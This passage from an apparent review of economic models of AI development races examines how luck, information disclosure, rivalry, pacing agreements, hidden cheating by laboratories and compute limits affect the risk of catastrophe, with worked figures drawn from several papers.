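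OpenAI's 80 percent share of the time in front could result from large advances if it had twice its rivals' research compute, or from small advances if its compute advantage was much smaller. Outsiders don't know how much compute each laboratory used for research, so they cannot calculate how often rivals should have overtaken OpenAI. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need dated internal records showing when each laboratory first used a method, how much compute the method saved, and when rivals began to use it.

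## Safety when chance plays a larger or smaller part in winning

Luck affects how much safety competitors give up. A laboratory gains little by skipping safety tests to save time if the winner is mostly a matter of luck, but skipping them can decide the race if the better model always wins. Predictable races are therefore usually more dangerous between closely matched rivals. When one competitor is well ahead, a race that depends more on luck can be more dangerous.

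### When the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score is certain to win. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

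A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins and its AI works, a team gets 1 − *η*, where *η* now stands for enmity. With *η* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Chance affects only the capabilities the teams start with. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret *μ* as how hard the AI is to develop relative to how hard it is to make fully safe. When *μ* is high, skill usually outweighs anything a team could gain by neglecting safety.

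Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can let it win and expect (1 − *η*)*s*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *Δ* is more than (1 − *η*)*s*, or in other words if *ηs* is more than *Δ*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that doesn't invite an attack:

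*s* = *Δ*/*η*, up to a maximum of 1

With maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when the lead is 0.5 and 90 percent when it is 0.1. Two equally capable teams take no precautions.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a case where each team knows only its own capability and a case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with maximum enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas.

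| Maximum capability *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *ηs*. But its AI is less safe when it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ηn*).

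A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. With two teams and maximum enmity, it sets its safety level at *s* = *x*/2, up to a maximum of 1. However, a weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker. Once *μ* is at least 2, doubling it makes a race between two weak teams a quarter as likely. Raising *μ* from 2 to 4, for example, cuts the risk from 33 to 8 percent. When all capabilities are public, a race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, and doubling *μ* makes that roughly half as likely.

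Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but under their formulas more information does not always increase the risk. If *η* is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, the risk is 42 percent when all capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. Only complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other settings.

Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That description fits less well now that laboratories can forecast some of the gains from extra compute.

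Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find when the same resources are divided among more firms. With *μ* = 2, maximum enmity and public capabilities, the risk rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five, because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

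### Letting the lower score win sometimes

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same payoffs for two states but add luck to the outcome. If *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ is the score of state *i*, and *k*ⱼ is its rival's, then

chance that *i* wins = e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *m* is decisiveness. This is the contest formula from the first section with performance on a logarithmic scale, so the odds depend on the difference between scores instead of their ratio. A state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 88 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model and in an all-pay auction.

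Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with searching through many ideas for one that works, and high decisiveness with improving an existing technology. On that reading, training a larger model with a known method is more decisive than looking for a new method.

For two equally capable states that know they are level, the payoffs give a simple formula. If one state lowers its safety by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and each extra win is worth *ηs*. The cost is *ε*/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. Setting *mηs*/4 equal to 1/2 gives

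*s* = 2/(*ηm*), up to a maximum of 1

With *η* = 0.9, both states choose full safety if *m* is below about 2.2. They choose a safety level of 0.44 at *m* = 5 and 0.22 at *m* = 10.

Halving enmity has the same effect here as halving decisiveness. Competitors have little control over how random research is, but they can change how bad it is for them to lose. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which firms agree in advance that the winner will donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and firms value donated money at 60 percent of money they keep, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. In the race without luck, a leader with an advantage of 0.4 would then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.64.

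### Careful leaders and reckless laggards

When one state is ahead, a larger role for luck reduces risk by making it less rewarding to cut corners, but increases risk by giving a reckless laggard a better chance of winning. The next table, calculated from Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs with *η* = 0.9 and public capabilities, compares evenly matched rivals with a race in which the leader is ahead by 1. With that lead, the leader could choose full safety and still be level with a rival that took no precautions.

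| Decisiveness *m* | Risk, level rivals | Risk, lead of 1 | Laggard's chance of winning, lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% | 5% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When rivals are level, risk never falls as the race becomes more decisive. When one leads by 1, risk rises and then falls. At *m* = 5, the leader is completely safe, but the laggard chooses a safety of only 0.34 and wins about one race in six. At *m* = 20, the laggard is even more reckless but hardly ever wins. At *m* = 2, the laggard wins more often than at *m* = 5 but is also more careful, because it gains less by neglecting safety.

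Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same general pattern when they average over all possible capabilities. If states know at most their own capability, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, the researchers can prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by luck. In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rises sharply at first as decisiveness increases, then declines slightly once *m* passes 20.

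These calculations assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Laboratories behind the frontier also release models, so their safety matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, as happens when a country cuts its carbon emissions. For evenly matched rivals with *m* = 5, weighting the two equally raises the risk of disaster from 56 to 76 percent.

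### When public information becomes safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revisit the curse of too much information. With *η* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public capabilities are safer than private ones when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a state that gives up a tenth of full safety beats an equal rival 65 percent of the time.

As luck plays a larger part in winning, states that know they are equally capable quickly raise their safety, because a slightly higher score no longer makes much difference to who wins. By contrast, a state that knows only its own capability expects its rival to be some distance ahead or behind. A little more luck barely changes its chance of winning, so it hardly changes its safety, and weak states keep taking large risks.

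The switch at 6 is specific to these parameter values. For the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent in both settings, so the extra danger of public information must disappear again as *m* grows without limit. It may persist when capabilities vary more, as with *μ* = 4 in the first table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it revealed that the two sides were close. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet capabilities were secret. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, which encouraged a rapid American build-up.

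The missile case supports the model only in part. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. If fear of being behind had been the main motive, the build-up would probably have slowed once the United States knew the true numbers.

The development of the atomic bomb better illustrates changing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it also became more willing to accept risks. But the country had entered the war in the meantime, which would have had the same effect even if the physics had remained uncertain.

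What competitors know about each other also depends on what they choose to disclose. A state may reveal its progress to discourage a rival or hide it to avoid provoking one, and AI laboratories do some of both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy. A disclosure policy would be most useful while the next advance is hard to predict. It could backfire if it revealed that two laboratories were almost level and that a little extra speed would decide the race.

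### Racing against a rival that pauses

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same contest formula to two states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Each state must either pause to make its system completely safe (*s* = 1) or race and accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins (*s* = 0.85). Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score, but a state that has paused can still win.

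Roussel and colleagues use a noise parameter *σ*, which equals 1/*m*. If the states are equally capable and only one of them races, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−0.15/*σ*))

This is 82 percent when *σ* is 0.1 and 68 percent when it is 0.2. Doubling the noise cuts the advantage from racing by almost half, from 32 percentage points to 18.

Their model also allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows the harm from a catastrophe at which evenly matched rivals change their behaviour when the winner takes everything. A harm of 1 is as bad as a safe win is good.

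| Noise *σ* | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the potential harm from a catastrophe falls between the two thresholds, each state prefers to do whatever the other does. Both would be better off if both paused, but neither wants to pause alone. More noise narrows this range and lets states pause when the potential harm is lower.

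Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. Suppose instead that superintelligence might be impossible, and that if it is, a state would be equally well off whether it had raced or paused. The expected gains and losses from racing would then all shrink in the same proportion, and the costs in the table would stay the same. The result that noise favours a pause therefore depends on luck in who wins, and does not establish that doubts about whether superintelligence is possible make a pause more attractive.

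In the model, a state that is far behind also has no reason to give up. With *σ* = 0.1, a laggard 0.3 behind a pausing leader has a 5 percent chance of winning if it pauses and 18 percent if it races, and it races unless the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 3.9. Even a state with almost no chance would race if the harm were below about 4.2, because racing multiplies its chance by more than four and the only downside is the risk of catastrophe if it wins. A real project would also need chips, staff and electricity, and a state with such poor prospects might not pay for them.

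The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did not have to pay to stay in the race either, and choosing "Unsafe" earned them more in each round. Players who were behind tended to choose it more often than those ahead. The evidence for this is weak, because across the 338 participants analysed, the effect of position is statistically significant only when the analysis includes each player's first choice. The effect of a rival's behaviour is clearer, as the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

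These results come from exploratory analyses. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful when unsafe choices carried a higher maximum risk, but they found no difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. The experiment suggests that people respond to their rivals. But because staying in the race cost nothing, it cannot show whether a laboratory with no hope of winning would drop out.

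### Are predictable races more dangerous?

Predictability makes a race more dangerous if the competitors are close, losing would hurt them badly and both stay in the race. Each can then greatly increase its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. In the public record of AI models, the lead often changes hands by a few index points, which suggests that the leading laboratories are often close. But a laboratory in second place still has paying customers, so its enmity, in the model's sense, may be well below 1.

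Nobody has measured decisiveness among AI laboratories. Gan, for example, sets the contest's sensitivity so that the laboratories in the model devote half their compute to research. A claim that today's AI race is decisive enough to make disclosure harmful would therefore be a guess.

The claim fails when predictability discourages the follower. In the steady races described earlier, a follower that cannot catch up gives up, and the leader slows down. The leader can then spend more on safety, although it may save the money instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues take both states' budgets as given, so neither state leaves the race in their model. If the follower could leave, a predictable race with a clear leader would look even safer.

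A laggard may also stay in the race without using dangerous technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap between leader and laggard reduces the risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high.

When luck plays a larger part in winning, more competitors stay in the race, as in Liu's model. How much danger this adds depends on which ones stay. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so nothing changes if the weakest of five teams leaves. If the second-place team leaves, the leader only has to consider the third team when choosing its level of safety.

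Large breakthroughs don't necessarily make a race less decisive. The table uses the previous section's combined model of compute and luck, with the same large and small advances and the same six-month lag. Both laboratories have equal compute, but one gains some effective compute by neglecting safety. The table shows how much of the time that laboratory would be in front.

| Advantage from neglecting safety | In front, large advances | In front, small advances |
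|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 59% |
| 50% | 82% | 94% |
| 100% | 82% | 99.8% |

When advances are large, the laboratories usually have the same number of exclusive advances, so even a 5 percent advantage puts one of them ahead. When advances are small, a single extra one is worth about 12 percent, which is enough to cancel a 5 percent advantage but not a much larger one. The race with large breakthroughs therefore gives laboratories more reason to neglect safety work if it slows them only a little, while the steadier race gives them more reason to neglect it if it halves their effective compute.

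In practice, benchmark errors and accidents of timing would obscure a 5 percent advantage, so the true figure for large advances is probably well below 82 percent. Even a laboratory that cannot predict the next breakthrough could know that, until it comes, saving a few weeks on safety tests might put it in first place.

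## Slowing down when progress is predictable, and what a breakthrough would change

An AI company can also reduce the danger by pacing, which means developing more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to do this, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. Economists have begun to model whether companies would keep to a slower pace. In most of these models, a company knows how fast its capabilities will grow, and the main uncertainty is whether there will be a disaster.

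### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh keep track of three quantities: the capabilities of the two firms, *A*₁ and *A*₂, and a safety threshold *X*, which stands for the state of safety research or of the institutions that manage the risk. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than a firm's full speed of 1. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above it:

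*D* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) − *X*

When *D* is zero or less, there is no risk. Above the threshold, the hazard rate is positive and stays the same or rises as *D* grows. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the risk of losing all future profits.

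Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, and both firms start at the threshold. If both keep to the threshold's speed, *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) a year. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but they face the hazard. They therefore do better by both racing if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the rival will race regardless, slowing to *g* reduces a firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, so the firm slows only if *λ* is higher than that.

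| Hazard *λ* | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

These results apply to firms that choose their speed based only on current capabilities and the threshold. When the hazard rises with *D*, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

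Suppose *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.25, *g* is one half and the interest rate is 8 percent. The limits on the hazard are then 2.5 and 15 percent a year. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, each firm's future is worth 18.2 years of current profit if both pace and 14.3 if both race. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race.

The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so expectations matter for a wider range of hazards when rivals do each other more harm. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which fall to 1 and 6 percent when *g* is 0.8.

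### How long cheating can stay hidden

In Fudenberg and Koh's variant with hidden capabilities, a new capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. To sustain pacing in the middle range, each firm goes at speed *g* as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival doing the same, and otherwise races for good. With a lag of *L* years, a firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds.

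The table gives the longest lag at which pacing survives, calculated from their formula with the numbers above.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.7 years |
| 4% | 2.1 years |
| 5% | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 11.2 years |

Pacing fails even with a short lag if the danger is below 2.5 percent, and works even with a long lag if the danger is above 15 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to internal research, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

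### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that advance at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop permanently. In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier, meaning the capability of the more advanced firm, gets at least as far as a monopolist would go, and no further than a firm would go if it kept wrongly believing that its equally advanced rival was about to stop.

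In each case, the firm continues until the hazard equals the rate at which further progress raises its profit. In one of their examples, the market grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of capability, and each unit of lead multiplies a firm's odds of winning a customer by about 2.7. When two firms are level, progress raises profit at a rate of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 units. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after 1.9 units.

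By these formulas, the chance of a disaster before the firms stop is 44 percent at the lower limit and 78 percent at the upper one. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these values, both firms continue to the upper limit. If customers were split evenly regardless of the firms' capabilities, both would stop after one unit, with a 22 percent chance of disaster.

The upper limit holds because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If news arrives faster, the firms do stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they can overshoot the limit. Under a further condition on profits, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

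The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in a setting where both firms would gain by stopping immediately. If trust is low, they always race until disaster. If it is intermediate, they may race or stop at once. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops.

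### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan puts numbers on the gap between racing and pacing. Capability *F* runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

speed of progress = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is a laboratory's compute and *x* the share it uses for capability research. Because of the square root, four times the research compute doubles the pace. The factor *φ*(*F*) rises tenfold between the two milestones, since better models help with research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories decide.

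For a constant research share, the months *T* from one milestone to the other follow from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

If laboratories use 50 percent of their compute, the period lasts 18 months. Halving that share extends it only to 22 months, because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. To extend the period to 69 months, laboratories have to cut the share to 0.06 percent. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, so even 0.06 percent of it would be more than all the compute they started with.

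Gan finds that those 69 months are best for three laboratories under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent because safety researchers have longer to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive. A racing laboratory would accept another month's delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083, whereas a cut of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from the reward for commercial leadership, which laboratories can take from each other but cannot increase by moving faster. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates.

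The 18 months are an assumption, however. Gan takes that figure, the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then adjusts the contest until racing laboratories choose a share of 50 percent. The model shows what a common rule would change if laboratories raced that fast, but it is not evidence that they do. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the best common share rises to 0.72 percent, which takes about 48 months by the formula.

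For some inputs the adjustment fails, and no strength of contest makes 50 percent an equilibrium:

- If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, slowing down adds too much time with models that are already dangerous.
- If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, impatience and the uncounted danger to others are enough to push laboratories past 50 percent without any contest.
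- The adjustment also fails if more than 79 percent of the danger comes from having capable models and the rest from training new ones.

If safety researchers learned nothing with time, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

If just one laboratory adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Even if every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk in the model would fall only to 54 percent, partly because the laboratories would race faster.

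### Where other models put the luck

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) lets the value of AGI move up and down at random, as in Weeds's model of the decision to invest. But these movements do not affect the value at which a firm chooses to deploy. The random outcome that matters is whether the AGI turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and this becomes more likely with more time spent on safety research.

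Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is worth 50 to the winner and nothing to the loser, the chance of alignment is one half, and a disaster costs each firm 100. Deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 10 = −35. Letting the rival deploy is worth −50. Each firm therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the cost of a disaster changes the payoffs to −85 and −100, but the advantage of going first stays at 15.

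Tan concludes that making a shared catastrophe larger does not deter firms from racing. This conclusion depends on comparing a firm's own deployment now with deployment now by an equally careful rival. If waiting let both firms continue their safety work, the size of the disaster would affect the decision again, as it does in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, models progress as random. Two states move through three levels of knowledge, and each state has a fixed chance of advancing in every period. A state can deploy early, which may succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster, or it can wait for the third level, where deployment is safe. In some of the examples, the chance of advancing is 25 percent. If neither state deploys, a rival at the first level then has a 43 percent chance of catching up with a leader at the second before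 the leader reaches the third.

A hostile rival may stop taking dangerous risks once it has caught up, which can improve safety. But safety advances can also make the race more dangerous. In one example, states hold back from using their most powerful version when each attempt has more than a 20 percent risk of disaster, but always use it when the risk is below 17 percent. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead them to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

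| Model | Progress | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Certain, at a chosen speed | Date of disaster |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Certain until the firm stops | Date of disaster; in the extensions, when news arrives and what type the rival is |
| Gan | Certain for a given amount of compute | Disaster, and who wins the prize |
| Tan | Value of AGI fluctuates | Whether AGI is aligned |
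| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Random steps | Progress, and the result of each deployment |

### A jump that looks like cheating

Fudenberg and Koh limit how fast a firm can advance, which rules out sudden jumps, and Gan leaves out random breakthrough dates. The effects of a breakthrough described below are inferences from their models, not results from the papers.

A jump in capability that doesn't come from cheating need not end pacing if firms can see each other's capabilities. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that is not too far above the threshold can wait for the other firm to catch up, after which both continue along the threshold. But a large enough jump can end pacing even if both firms make it together. Suppose a newly published method lifts two equally capable firms above the threshold, with a hazard of 4 percent and the other numbers as before.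 They will wait for safety research to catch up if the jump equals less than 2.1 years of full-speed development. After a bigger jump, they would have to pause for more than 4.2 years while still exposed to the danger, and both would rather race.

Hidden development is harder to handle, because a firm that suddenly reveals a much better model may have found a new method or may have been racing in secret. Suppose an agreement treats more than doubling efficiency within six months as cheating. In the earlier model of compute and luck, a laboratory makes either threefold advances once every two years or 12 percent advances five times a year. An honest laboratory would break the rule by chance in 22 percent of six-month periods with the large advances, but in only 1.4 percent with the small ones.

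Suppose also that a firm thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of being a cheat, and that a cheat has an 80 percent chance of breaking the rule. When the firm sees a violation, it should raise its estimate that the rival is cheating to 86 percent if advances are small, but only to 29 percent if they are large. If advances are large, a firm that responded to every violation by racing would usually be punishing an honest rival. If it ignored violations, cheats could pass off extra compute as a discovery.

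A false alarm is worse when the response is hard to undo. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals from 2025 and 2026 in which the United States and China would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Under these proposals, a state would need a way to prove quickly that its progress came from a new method, perhaps by showing the method to an evaluator both sides accept.

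### When the leader pauses

If the leader slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, its rival may catch up but cannot overtake it, because both firms pace once they are level. A breakthrough could let the rival overtake the leader.

Suppose again that laboratory A has twice the compute of laboratory B and that advances take six months to spread. A stops adding compute for three months but continues to work on methods, while B's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. A's compute advantage falls from 2 times to 1.34 times. If advances are small, B now needs three more advances than A to lead, instead of seven. Its chance of leading at the end of the pause is about 13 percent, compared with 0.2 percent without the pause.

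If advances are large, B's chance of overtaking A is 18 percent with or without the pause, because B needs a single threefold advance either way. A leader in a race with large breakthroughs therefore gives up less security by pausing briefly than a leader whose compute advantage protects it well. But after a pause of a little over five months, B would have more compute than A, and A would need a breakthrough of its own to regain the lead.

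### What a limit on compute can hold back

A fixed limit on chips constrains AI progress less as methods improve, because effective compute keeps growing. The table shows how long improvements in methods would take to make up for a tenfold cut in compute. It uses three of the earlier estimates of yearly progress and assumes that the cut does not slow the search for better methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to offset the cut |
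|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 5 years |
| 3.5 times | 22 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |

If methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year, a regulator would have to lower the compute limit by 71 percent a year to hold effective compute steady. A breakthrough that tripled efficiency on top of that trend would immediately use up more than ten of the 22 months, and the regulator might not learn of it until later.

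Rules on research shares have the same weakness. If a breakthrough at the start of Gan's period had the same effect as three times the compute, the pace at a given level of capability would rise by a factor of √3. If the shares stayed the same, the racing laboratories would finish in 12.5 months instead of 18, and laboratories under the common rule would finish in 60 months instead of 69. The common rule would still slow development a great deal, but safety researchers would have nine months less than planned.

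The search for methods probably would slow, however, because many ideas can be tested only at large scale. In the earlier example, a laboratory runs 200 tests a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success. If a limit cuts this to 20 tests of the same size, the average falls from two improvements a year to one every five years. Progress would also be less regular, with a standard deviation of more than twice the yearly average instead of about 70 percent. A regulator might see no progress for several years and wrongly conclude that the limit had stopped it.

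Monitors also have something physical to watch, because a data centre, or a training run that occupies most of one, is harder to hide than an idea. Monitoring works less well for advances like the transformer, which needed little compute to test. A laboratory could test such an idea within almost any compute limit, or on chips it claims to be using for customers. The limit would still restrict the laboratory when it wanted to use the idea in a much larger model.

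Another approach is to limit risk instead of compute. Gan describes an AI Futures Project proposal from August 2026 in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. In the project's worked example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. A cap on risk would apply to a new system however little compute went into it. But assessors would have the least experience with systems built by an unfamiliar method, so their estimates would be least reliable just after a breakthrough.

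Tan expects monitoring, for example of AI hardware, to calm a race while both sides can see that AGI is far off, but to provoke a sprint when one side sees that the other is close. An unforeseen advance could start the sprint without warning, because an estimate that a rival is two years away is based on the rival continuing to use known methods. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the numerical example above, promising the loser about 45 percent of AGI's value would keep the firms from deploying AGI until it was worth 220, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two firms jointly. The agreement would weaken the motive to sprint whether a lead came from more compute or from a breakthrough.
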